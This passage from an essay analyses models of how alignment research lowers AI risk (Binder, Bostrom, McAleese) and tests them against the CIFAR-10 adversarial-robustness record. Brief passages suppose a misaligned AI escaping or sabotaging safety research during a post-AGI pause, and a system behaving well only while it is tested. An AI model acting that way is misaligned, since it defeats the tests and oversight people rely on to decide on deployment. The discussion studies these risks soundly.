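The effect wears off if the field stops growing. If the field in the example grew for ten years and then held its numbers steady, the next year's work would still add 10% to total research, but a year's work ten years later would add only 5%. Cotton-Barratt points out that a field can't take a growing share of the economy indefinitely. A pause would preserve the growth only if funders and universities kept recruiting people into alignment research during it.

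Davidson gets the same effect in his forecasts by counting each 1% rise in total researcher-years as one attempt at AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. A field that grows exponentially then makes the same number of attempts every year. He bases this definition partly on twentieth-century research, in which the workforce grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate.

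Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, tested something close to this on 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020. They estimated knowledge from the citation network, using the difference between two kinds of entropy to measure how much structure citations give the literature. The number of papers grew exponentially, while the knowledge measure grew almost linearly. The knowledge measure also grew almost linearly for 7.6 million patents. Within disciplines, the slope sometimes changed, often near a major breakthrough.

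The measure partly guarantees this result, which makes it weaker evidence that growing effort produces steady progress than it first appears. An entropy over n papers cannot exceed the logarithm of n, and if n grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. The measure could have grown more slowly than that limit, so the result is still some evidence, but it could never have shown knowledge growing exponentially for long. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their index is new and ignores the papers' content.

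Steady progress from growing effort might also occur because discoveries need calendar time, for instance because one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next, and most of the extra people add little. In that case a delay keeps its value even if the field stops hiring, whereas under logarithmic returns the value of each further year would fall. We can't tell these explanations apart from the records of drug approvals and scientific discoveries, because effort grew over time in both.

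### How long problems stay open

A reader of the 2014 post asked whether any set of solved problems had followed a Pareto distribution. Mathematics has the best records, because people usually know when a conjecture was posed and when it was proved. The research group AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded how long each had stayed open (Bergal, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). The fraction still unsolved fell exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. This corresponds to a constant chance of being solved of about 0.6% a year, or 1 in 170, however old the conjecture is.

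The data can fit a Pareto distribution because mathematicians didn't work at a steady pace. With steady work, the distribution would make that chance fall with age, but when effort grows exponentially at a rate g, it predicts a constant yearly chance of a · g. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, estimated that the rate of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth of world population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. Dividing the 0.6% yearly chance by 2% gives an a of 0.3. This is a rough estimate, because they thought population growth probably understated the growth in mathematicians. If the number of mathematicians grew by 4% a year, a would be 0.15.

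The match isn't complete either. A new conjecture starts with no work behind it, so the total work on it grows quickly at first. With a = 0.3 and effort growing at 2% a year, the yearly chance of a proof would fall from about 1.8% after 20 years to 0.7% after 100, rather than stay constant. The records are probably least reliable for a conjecture's early decades, though. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list, also from Wikipedia, was missing many conjectures that mathematicians had solved within a few decades, since a problem tends to become famous by staying unsolved. Bergal lists the same bias and adds that people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved.

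Hisano and Sornette studied 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been solved. Their best simple estimate was a constant 1% chance of a solution each year, but three other distributions fitted about as well, and they concluded that population growth hid the true pattern. They still used the estimate to give a 41% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. Nobody did, which was the more likely outcome under that forecast. Kang and colleagues also looked at 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in the time between posing and proof. Their sample excludes unsolved conjectures, so it can't be used to estimate the yearly chance of solving an open problem.

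Language models may soon provide a better test. Scientific American reports that they have been helping mathematicians with the open problems left by Paul Erdős, mostly by searching the literature, and that in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. If open conjectures start being resolved much faster, that would suggest that progress depends on effort rather than time.

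Davidson considered conjectures the best-documented comparison for AGI but also the least informative, and there's little reason to think they resemble alignment much more closely. Here they mainly show that a constant chance of success per year and a falling chance per unit of work can describe the same history.

### Where ignorance runs out

The Pareto distribution gives a real chance of success in the very next minute of work, but researchers often know that a solution isn't that close. Anyone following fusion can see that another $100 today won't produce a working reactor. Similarly, an alignment researcher may be confident that the next six months won't bring a solution but not know whether it is ten years away or a hundred. The chance of success then stays flat at first and rises later than the formula predicts. This matters little to someone choosing where to put money now, since the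 work will count towards a solution whenever it comes. But if a company is about to launch an advanced AI system, the extra research time from a short delay falls in the flat part of the curve, where it adds little to the chance of success.

A known minimum length is a stronger form of the same knowledge. If part of the job is predictable and takes 1,000 units, the whole job must take at least that long, and the probability of finishing may be concentrated just above that point. For example, an alignment method might need five years of testing before anyone could trust it, and designing it might take between one and 100 years, with every doubling of the design time equally likely. The chance of success would then be zero for six years, 15% after seven and 30% after nine. A delay of only five years would be wasted, while the seventh year would add far more to the chance of success than any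 year in the earlier table.

People may also know a slow method that is sure to work. The chance of success then rises roughly logarithmically while they look for a quicker one, and jumps when the slow method is finished. Raising human intelligence first, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, would be such a method if someone could show that it works and how long it takes.

How well the law for fields applies depends on whether alignment is one problem or many. If each solved problem removes part of the danger, the gains add up and the curve can be logarithmic from the start. But if safety requires solving several problems together, their chances multiply. If two independent problems each have the earlier 3% chance of being solved after one year and 20% after ten, the chance of solving both is 0.1% after one year and 4% after ten. The yearly gain would rise for the first nine years, to about half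 a percentage point, and then shrink. Davidson found the same effect when he modelled AGI as several goals that researchers must all reach, which lowered the chances in the early decades.

Returns can also be better than logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt expected this early in a field, and cited a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors. The relation was logarithmic in mature fields but closer to a square root in young ones, where four times as many people produced about twice as many first-rate contributors. It is unclear whether counting such people is a good way to measure progress. Alignment is young enough that the square root could be the better guide. If so, another ten years after the first nine would increase progress by about 45%.

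Returns can also be logarithmic when ideas vary widely in quality. If quality follows an exponential distribution, the best of 10 ideas is expected to be 2.9 times as good as the average idea, the best of 100 is 5.2 times as good and the best of 1,000 is 7.5 times as good, so each tenfold increase in ideas adds about the same amount. If quality instead follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, the figures are 2.8, 8.9 and 28, and each tenfold increase multiplies the quality of the best idea by about three. But researchers only get these gains if they can pick out the best idea, and in alignment the ideas that look best may be the ones whose flaws nobody has found yet.

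## A fixed percentage of risk removed each year: the models of Binder and Bostrom

Some models assume a yearly rate of progress instead of estimating how hard alignment is. The simplest is McAleese's linear curve from 2022. He guessed that an AI far more capable than people, if built that year, would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, alignment would take about 50 years to solve. He expected easy discoveries to run out, but also expected the field to grow and its work to become more relevant as AI systems came to resemble the dangerous ones. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out.

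A reviewer of McAleese's project doubted that a percentage point of risk would be as easy to remove at 2% as at 50%, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. If each unit of research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk, reducing the risk from 2% to 1% takes about 34 times as much research as reducing it from 50% to 49%. McAleese replied that he might have underestimated diminishing returns.

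The exponential curve holds that fraction constant. If the risk starts at p0 and falls by a fraction g each year, the risk after t years is

p(t) = p0 · (1 − g)^t = p0 · e^(−rt), with r = −ln(1 − g).

Starting from 50% with g = 10%, the first year removes 5 percentage points, the tenth removes 1.9 and the twentieth removes 0.7.

This curve implies that researchers who have not yet solved alignment have the same chance of solving it in any year, however long they have already worked on it. This can be true even in a field with diminishing returns, because a Pareto curve becomes exponential over time when total research grows by a constant percentage each year.

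### Binder's stopping rule

Binder's 2021 model uses this curve to ask when humanity should stop waiting. Each year there is a chance λ that something other than AI ends humanity. People can build a superintelligent AI whenever they choose, and it turns out aligned with probability a(t). An aligned AI removes all other existential risks, and a misaligned one causes extinction. The chance of a good outcome from a launch at time t is the chance of surviving until then multiplied by a(t). Another year of waiting lowers the first factor by a fraction λ and raises the second by a fraction a′/a, so waiting helps as long as

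a′(t) / a(t) > λ.

Suppose the background risk λ is 0.1% a year and research removes a fraction r = 10% of the AI risk each year. When the AI risk is 20%, one more year of research raises the chance of alignment from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, or 25 times the background risk. When the AI risk has fallen to 1%, another year removes only 0.1 percentage points, which is about equal to the background risk. The best time to launch is when the AI risk reaches λ/(λ + r), or about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

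In this model, waiting forever is never right if the background risk stays above some minimum. Humanity would eventually die out from something else, so even a very dangerous launch is better than none. This conclusion depends on the assumption that an aligned AI would remove the other risks. McAleese also assumed this, and his reviewer questioned it. If an aligned AI removed only some of those risks, waiting would do less harm and the best launch date would be later.

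Binder points out that the rule depends only on the next moment. Suppose the chance of success will stay at 40% for ten years and then jump to 90%. The first year of waiting brings no gain, so following the rule means launching now, although waiting ten years would add only about 1% in background risk and more than double the chance of success. The rule can fail in this way on the flat left end of a logistic curve, or when alignment is known to take some minimum time, but not on the exponential curve.

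### Bostrom's basic model

Bostrom keeps the exponential curve but counts a different harm from waiting, the deaths of people now alive. He estimates their average remaining life expectancy at 40 years by subtracting the world's median age from its life expectancy at birth and rounding. That gives a death rate, m0, of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. He assumes that after a successful launch, AI-designed medicine would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, m1 = 1/1,400 a year, and so raise life expectancy to 1,400 years.

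If the only options were to launch now or never, a launch with a risk x of killing everyone would give an expected (1 − x) · 1,400 years of life. This is more than the 40 years expected without AI as long as x is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

When people can also choose the date, expected remaining life with a launch at time t is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) / m1.

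The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that a person is still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is greatest at

t* = (1/r) · ln[ p0 · (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, r is 0.1054, m0 + r is 0.1304 and m0 − m1 is 0.0243. The expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.1304 / 0.0243, or about 2.68, and its natural logarithm is 0.987. Dividing by r gives a best launch time of 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to 18.6%, and expected remaining life has risen from 700 years to about 910. Launching after five years or after fifteen gives about 875 years, so launching about five years too early or too late lowers expected remaining life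 by only about 4%.

Setting the gain from one more year equal to its cost gives a condition that also works for other curves. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

slope + m1 > m0 · (chance of success).

The slope is the rise in the chance of success over the next year, and m1 stands for the extra year of ordinary life. The right-hand side is the chance that a person dies during the year and so misses a launch that would have gone well. In the example, the two sides are equal after 9.4 years, when the slope is 1.96 points, m1 adds 0.07, and the right-hand side is 2.5% of 81.4%, or 2.03 points.

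With these values, another year of research must add about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of success to justify waiting when that chance is 50%, and about 2.4 points when success is nearly certain. Ana, from the earlier example, should wait, because another year adds 6 points to her 10% chance. Ben should launch now, because another year adds half a point and he would need 1.7. Chloe would need only 0.18 points, but another year adds 0.1. If her curve stays that flat, she should also launch now, even though she expects a 90% chance of disaster.

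### Why very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch

Bostrom calculated the best delay for seven starting risks and seven rates of progress, then repeated the calculation with different values. These are his results for a starting risk of 50%. Each version keeps the changes made in earlier versions.

| Risk removed per year | Basic model | Future years discounted at 3% | Life after launch twice as good | Aversion to risk | Risk at launch in the last version |
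|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now | 50% |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now | 1.9 years | 49.9% |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.3% |
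| 99% | 11.9 months | 11.9 months | 10.6 months | 11.3 months | 0.6% |

In the basic model with a starting risk of 50%, progress of 1% a year removes half a percentage point of risk in the first year, less than the 1.2 points needed to make up for the deaths. Later years remove even less, so no delay is worthwhile. At 90% a year, the risk falls to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two, so further delay soon gains almost nothing. Waiting is most useful when progress is fast enough to make up for the deaths but too slow to remove most of the risk quickly. Launching immediately is best whenever progress is slower than about 2.3% a year. The longest optimal delay is 9.6 years, at about 7.6% a year.

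Higher starting risks can justify longer delays, because people who die during the delay lose less if the launch would probably have failed anyway. At a starting risk of 99%, progress of 0.1% a year gives a delay of 58 years. With progress of 1% a year, the published results give 14.3 years for starting risks of both 80% and 95%. The formula gives 31.4 years for 95%, so one of the two published entries is probably a copying mistake.

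The other versions keep the same rate of safety progress but change what people value. A 3% discount rate makes distant years count for less. A person's remaining life is then worth about 18 undiscounted years without a launch and about 33 after a successful one, so launching with a 50% chance of success is worth less than not launching, unless research lowers the risk first. Doubling the quality of life after a launch favours an earlier date. Bostrom then adds risk aversion, using estimates from health economics, since few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them.

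When research removes 1% of the risk a year, the optimal wait before launch ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on these choices. When it removes at least half the risk each year, the waits in all four versions are within about eight months of each other. People who expect slow progress therefore need to decide what they value before they can use the model to choose a launch date.

### The same rate on a logistic curve

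Bostrom argues that an early launch can raise life expectancy even on very pessimistic assumptions about the risk. This is easier to show with the exponential curve because it has no flat start. Removing a tenth of a 99% risk in one year raises the chance of success from 1% to 10.9%. A logistic curve with the same k of 0.105 also removes about 10% of the risk each year once success is likely, but in the first year it raises the chance from 1% to only 1.1%.

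This changes the best launch date a great deal when the starting risk is high. At a starting risk of 99%, the exponential curve gives a delay of 15.9 years in the basic model. The logistic curve gives about 55 years, because the chance of success takes decades to become high enough to justify launching. At a starting risk of 50%, the exponential and logistic curves give 9.4 and 11.6 years.

Anyone who agrees with Coral that extra time does little to help a team without the security mindset should not use the exponential curve to choose a date, even if they accept all of Bostrom's value judgements.

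### Research after AGI exists

The models so far use the same rate of progress every year. Bostrom thinks the rate will probably change once developers have a system capable enough to be AGI but have not yet deployed it widely. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and on theory, without knowing which algorithms the first AGI will use. Afterwards they can run the real system in confined conditions, watch how it fails as they slowly raise its abilities, and use it to help with the research. He expects a burst of progress, then a slowdown as the most promising ideas run out.

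He gives the pause after AGI four periods:

| Period after AGI exists | Length | Risk removed per year | Where a 50% risk ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 34.8% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26.1% |
| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 20.2% or 15.4% |
| Slow progress | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly from there |

The rates are yearly, so the burst removes 30% of the risk in its 3.6 months, not 70%. The first 1.3 years remove about 48%. At the 5% a year that Bostrom assumes for some of his scenarios before AGI, the same reduction would take almost 13 years. Starting from a 50% risk, 1.3 years of research would lower the risk by about 24 percentage points if done after AGI exists, compared with about 3 if done beforehand.

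His eight scenarios differ in how long it takes to reach AGI and in the rate of progress before it, which is also the rate in the moderate period after it. When AGI exists at the outset, only the later period uses that rate. The starting risk is the risk today, so research before AGI lowers it before the pause begins. These are the pauses that maximise expected value with the 3% discount rate, the doubled quality of life and the aversion to risk:

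| Years until AGI | Moderate rate | Pause, 20% risk today | Pause, 50% risk today | Pause, 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 0 | 10% | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 5% | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 5 | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 | 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |
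| 20 | 5% | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 10% | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Many of the pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the times when the assumed rate drops. A real burst would probably fade gradually, and nobody knows how long it would last. If there is a burst, the table supports a short pause after AGI, but it can't show whether the pause should last four months or sixteen.

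Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up the development of AGI. Suppose the risk today is 50%, AGI is 20 years away and research before it removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Without acceleration, the best plan launches about 21 years from now at a risk of about 10%. If AGI can be built immediately, the best plan is to do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. This adds 16 points of risk but brings the benefits almost 20 years sooner. Bostrom sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When AGI is five years away and the risk today is 80% or more, hurrying is no longer the best plan in the model, because the research done in those years is worth the delay.

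The recommendation to hurry depends heavily on the burst. It also assumes that nothing irreversible happens while researchers study the system. A capable and misaligned AI might escape during the pause or sabotage the safety research it is helping with, in which case some of the launch risk would begin as soon as the system exists. More years of research before AGI would lower that part of the risk, but a pause afterwards would come too late to do so.

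The pause must also be possible. Bostrom notes that the leading developer's advantage seems to be a few months, which could cover the 3.6-month burst but not the following year. If competition leaves no room for a pause, hurrying towards AGI loses the research that would have come first and gains nothing. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by moving development to less careful countries, or by coming too early and making people unwilling to pause when a pause would help more.

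### What safety tests add

The models above assume that the decision-maker always knows the risk. In practice nobody does, and more time is valuable partly because it helps people find out. Bostrom therefore adds a version in which the risk when AGI first exists could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Research lowers the risk on the same schedule as before, whatever its true value. Each time the risk has fallen by another 20%, developers run a safety test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

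Before any tests, the average risk is 50%. By the first test, about two months into the burst, research has lowered the average to 40%. If the system passes, Bayes' rule shifts belief towards the safer possibilities and the average falls to about 24%. If it fails, the average rises to about 64%. The developers learn a lot from one test about whether a system is terrible, but little about whether its risk is 10% or 20%.

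With tests, the best plan is a rule for responding to their results rather than a fixed launch date. When AGI exists at the outset and the moderate rate is 5%, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. When the moderate rate is 10%, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. This happens because tests let developers release the systems that keep passing, instead of holding every system back long enough to guard against the worst possibilities. Tests raise expected value in all eight scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.6%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are rare and not very sensitive.

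A dangerous system fails his tests in proportion to how dangerous it is. Real tests may not work this way, because a system that knows it is being tested could behave well until the launch. Passing would then be weak evidence that the system is safe, and launching early after a string of passes would be a mistake. Tests also help only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

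### The same curve with a different cost of delay

The exponential curve predicts how fast research reduces risk. It does not say how much risk is acceptable or what a year of delay costs. Four different costs give very different launch dates on the same curve, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year:

| Cost of a year's delay | Yearly rate | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
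| Extinction from natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change, by McAleese's estimate | 0.003% | 71 years | 0.03% |
| Extinction from all causes other than AI, in Binder's example | 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| Destruction of a state that fears a nuclear attack, at an assumed rate | 1% | 17 years | 8.7% |
| Deaths of people now alive, in Bostrom's basic model | 2.5% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |

McAleese's estimate leaves out future technologies such as engineered pandemics. He put the chance of catastrophe from those at about 8% over the century, and including it would bring his yearly rate close to Binder's.

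The contrast is even sharper with McAleese's linear curve, where a year of research raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, a relative gain of 2%. This is far more than any yearly chance of extinction in the table, so someone who wants humanity to survive should wait the full 50 years. But it is less than the 2.5% of people who die each year, so someone who counts only the lives of existing people should launch immediately, even with the same forecast of what research will achieve.

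The best pause also depends on how long a person has left to live. In the basic model, someone with ten years left would want a launch after about four months, and someone with sixty years left would wait almost 13 years. Better medicine would lengthen the best pause by lowering the death rate before launch. With AGI available now and a 50% risk that falls by a moderate 5% a year, Bostrom finds that the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 if that death rate drops to 1 in 1,400. Adding a 1.5% discount rate lengthens it to 14.9 years.

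Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, an approach he calls person-affecting, and he says that he may never write the analysis that would include them. Readers objected strongly to this choice. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Others said that existing people care about what happens after them, so even a calculation limited to them should include the survival of humanity. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that working out its consequences was useful because it could be part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments in practice do much more for their present citizens than for all the people who might one day live.

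One critic considered an example in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its remaining value each year. The basic model recommends launching after about nine years, when the risk is still about 32% and expected remaining life is 774 years. Waiting several more decades would greatly reduce the risk, but most people alive today would be dead by then. The critic compared the recommended launch with a policy that is certain to kill 32% of humanity and give everyone else the long life. The two are equally good under the model, yet nearly everyone would find the certain killing horrible. And anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the launch is worse, because it might leave no survivors to rebuild.

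Bostrom replied to an earlier version of this argument that killing people deliberately may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, even when the numbers are the same. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are fair reasons to treat the cases differently, but the point about future generations doesn't depend on comparing them.

Even a modest concern for the future would delay the launch. Suppose someone values humanity's survival of the launch as highly as 1,400 years of their own life, and ignores other causes of extinction. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, they would wait about 17 years instead of 9.4, and launch at a risk of about 8%. If they valued survival ten times as highly, they would wait about 39 years and launch at a risk below 1%. The 32% in the critic's example therefore results mainly from giving future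 generations no weight.

The same critic thought the model might imply postponing launch forever. If the best wait is three years today, it could still be three years next year, since a new set of people would be alive. The basic model doesn't have this problem, because the best time to launch is when the risk falls to a fixed level, and each year of research brings the risk closer to it. But people might keep postponing for other reasons. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water and then hesitates at the edge. He adds that the people who control the decision may usually be neither very old nor very sick, and each new group could have its own reasons to wait.

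### Where the rates come from

Nobody has measured the percentage of risk that a year of alignment research removes. McAleese called his estimate of one percentage point a year very uncertain and thought being right within a factor of ten was enough. That is accurate enough for his comparison with other causes of extinction, which are hundreds of times smaller, but not for Bostrom's model, where raising the rate from 1% to 10% a year changes the best choice from launching now to waiting nine years. Binder chose 10% to get a feel for the answer. Bostrom covers rates from 0% to 99% and says some are perhaps unrealistically extreme. He chose the numbers for the four periods after AGI to make the idea concrete, and his reasons for expecting a burst and a slowdown in progress don't establish how large either would be.

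If the Pareto curve discussed earlier has an exponent of 0.3 and total research grows by a ninth each year, the field removes about 3.1% of the remaining risk a year. In Bostrom's basic model, a 50% starting risk would then justify a delay of a little under five years, until the risk had fallen to 43%. But the exponent was only an illustration, and if research grew slightly more slowly, the annual reduction would fall below the 2.3% needed to justify any delay in the model.

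Removing a fixed percentage of the risk each year also implies that research can eventually remove all of it, but some risk may remain because people could mishandle a method that works. If 10 of the initial 50 percentage points were permanent and research removed 10% of the remaining non-permanent risk each year, the best delay would be about 8.3 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 27%.

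The risk at launch can't be observed beforehand, so there is no record of it for estimating a rate. Researchers do have records of how often AI systems fail particular tests, and these show whether failures have fallen by a steady percentage each year. Applying that rate to the risk of catastrophe requires assuming that a system that fails half as often on the test is half as likely to cause a disaster.

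## Test record: image classifiers that resist manipulated inputs, 2017 to 2026

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label, such as "ship" or "cat". Changes that a person would barely notice can make it choose the wrong label, and these failures appear when somebody searches for them. Researchers have known about the problem since 2013, and their attempts to fix it have produced probably the longest consistent record of scores for any AI safety problem.

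The most popular version of the test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The tester may change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of 10,000 altered pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. An ordinary classifier gets about 95% of the unaltered pictures right and 0% of the altered ones.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, because researchers had often tested their own defences with tests that were too weak. They run the same four automated tests on every classifier and count a picture only if the classifier passes all four. If a stronger test later lowers a classifier's score, they publish the lower number. They also scored older classifiers, so results from different years are comparable.

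### The scores

The record starts with Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their method, adversarial training, alters the training pictures to mislead the classifier as much as the rules allow, then teaches it to label them correctly. On their own hardest tests, their best CIFAR-10 classifier scored 45.8% and their handwritten-digit classifier scored 89%. The CIFAR-10 classifier got 87.3% of untouched pictures right, against 95.2% for the same network with ordinary training. They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

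An early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard lists the 2017 method at 44.0% on the standard tests. The later scores come from the table that Croce and colleagues publish with their software. The last column shows the proportional drop in the failure rate that year.

| Year | Best score so far | Gain in points | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.0% | | |
| 2018 | 44.0% | 0 | 0% |
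| 2019 | 59.5% | 15.5 | 27.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 6.3 | 15.7% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 0.7 | 2.0% |
| 2022 | 66.6% | 0 | 0% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 4.5 | 13.5% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 2.6 | 9.1% |

The leaderboard has no later record. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 defences and found none published after 2024. He gives the top score as 75.3%, for a classifier adjusted after training with a 2024 method called MeanSparse. Croce and colleagues list the same classifier at 73.1%, probably because a stronger test lowered its score. Both MeanSparse classifiers on their list score lower than the classifiers they modify, so I have left the method out of the record.

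Researchers may have kept improving their classifiers but stopped submitting them to the leaderboard. But *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, February 2026) still treats a training recipe from 2023 as the state of the art. It reports consistent gains from adding a step to that recipe, on networks much smaller than the 2024 record holder.

### What bought the gains

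Every record in the table uses adversarial training. The later gains came mostly from giving the 2017 idea more to work with.

The 2019 record used extra unlabeled photographs. The 2020 project published several versions of its classifier, so the effect of extra photographs can be separated from the effect of network size. Its largest network scored 57.1% without extra photographs and 65.9% with them. A smaller network with the extra photographs scored 62.8%. The extra photographs therefore added about 9 points and the larger network about 3.

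Photographs of the right kind are scarce, so researchers began training classifiers on AI-generated pictures. In 2021, a classifier trained on 100 million generated pictures scored 66.1%, almost as high as the best one trained on extra real photographs. The 2023 recipe used half as many generated pictures, from a better generator, and reached 70.7%. A change to the network's design added another 0.4 points, setting that year's record. Part of the 2023 gain therefore came from progress in image generation, which researchers pursue for other purposes.

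Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that the 2023 recipe used too large a network for its amount of data. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of the size, trained on more pictures, scored 71.6%, about 0.9 points higher. More computation and 500 million training pictures raised the score to 73.7%.

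### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far this could go. They trained hundreds of classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of generated data, and fitted the error with a formula. For perfect data it is

error = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the size of the network, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the error that remains however large both become. Each doubling of the network removes the same fraction of the first term, and each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the second. This is close to the Pareto curve from Cotton-Barratt's model, with computing in place of research effort and a ceiling on top.

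"Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies" (2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy near 90%. Reaching it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. The 2024 record took a little over 10^21, so the last 16 or 17 points would take roughly a billion times as much computation as everything up to that point.

A classifier can't score 100% because some of the altered pictures no longer match their labels. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 pictures that had fooled the best classifier. Assuming they would have got all the other pictures right, their average score on the whole test would be 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid, and in 39% of those the alteration had produced a clear image of something else. With the invalid pictures removed, the classifier scored 79.5%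 and the three people averaged 96.5%.

Two methods gave nearly the same ceiling, which is encouraging, but neither is strong evidence on its own. The formula extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude, and the human figure relies on three colleagues and a generous assumption about the pictures they didn't see. Still, about 10 of the remaining 26 percentage points of failure probably come from the test itself, and research on classifiers would not remove them.

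### Which curve fits

The table below compares the record with three curves, each drawn through the scores for 2017 and 2024. On the straight line, the score rises 4.2 points a year. On the second curve, the failure rate falls by 10.2% of its current value each year, as in the models of Binder and Bostrom. On the logarithmic curve, the score rises 9.9 points each time the number of years since 2016 doubles.

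| Year | Record | Straight line | Fixed share of failures | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.5% | 52.5% | 54.9% | 59.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 63.8% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 61.0% | 63.7% | 67.0% |
| 2022 | 66.6% | 65.2% | 67.4% | 69.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 69.5% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| 2026 | 73.7% | 82.2% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

The straight line is clearly wrong, and a logistic curve through the same two points does little better, giving 58% for 2020. Researchers removed about 15% of the remaining failures a year up to 2020 and 6% a year from 2020 to 2024, so the share wasn't fixed. A fixed share of 10.2% still looks reasonable over the whole period, and it is close to the 10% that Binder picked as an illustration. Measuring progress towards a ceiling of 90% instead of 100% gives 19% and 9%, so the ceiling doesn't explain the slowdown.

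The logarithmic curve fits best, but I chose its starting year to make it fit. If it starts in 2013, when the problem became known, it misses by about 5 points in both 2020 and 2026. With so few data points, the safest description is that returns diminish, somewhat more sharply than a fixed yearly percentage would imply.

Returns to effort may have shrunk faster still. If returns were logarithmic and effort grew exponentially, the record would follow a straight line in calendar time, but it bends. RobustBench's website reported more than 2,000 papers on the subject in late 2020, and Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 the following year, when the record rose by 0.7 points. Papers are a poor measure of useful work, but a constant return per doubling of effort seems unlikely to produce this pattern.

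Mądry and colleagues found that an earlier form of adversarial training, which needed less computing, gave no protection against their stronger tests at this size of alteration. The score had therefore probably stayed near zero from 2013 until one method took it to 44% in 2017. The curve is flat, then jumps, then levels off. Anyone using the trend to estimate the value of another year would have put it at zero in 2016 and far too high in 2020. Another jump is possible if someone finds a better idea than adversarial training, but the formula above can't predict one, because it describes only what more data and computing would add to the present method.

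### From a score to a chance of success

The score measures the share of manipulated pictures that a classifier still labels correctly, while a success curve plots the chance that nothing goes badly wrong, and the two can have different shapes. Suppose a system is safe only if it withstands ten independent attempts, each on a different picture. The chance of withstanding all ten is 0.03% with the 2017 classifier, 1.5% with the 2020 record and 4.7% with the 2024 record. That chance rose by about 0.5 percentage points a year before 2020 and 0.8 afterwards, so progress on this measure sped up while gains in the score slowed down. At the human level of 90.5%, the chance would be 37%.

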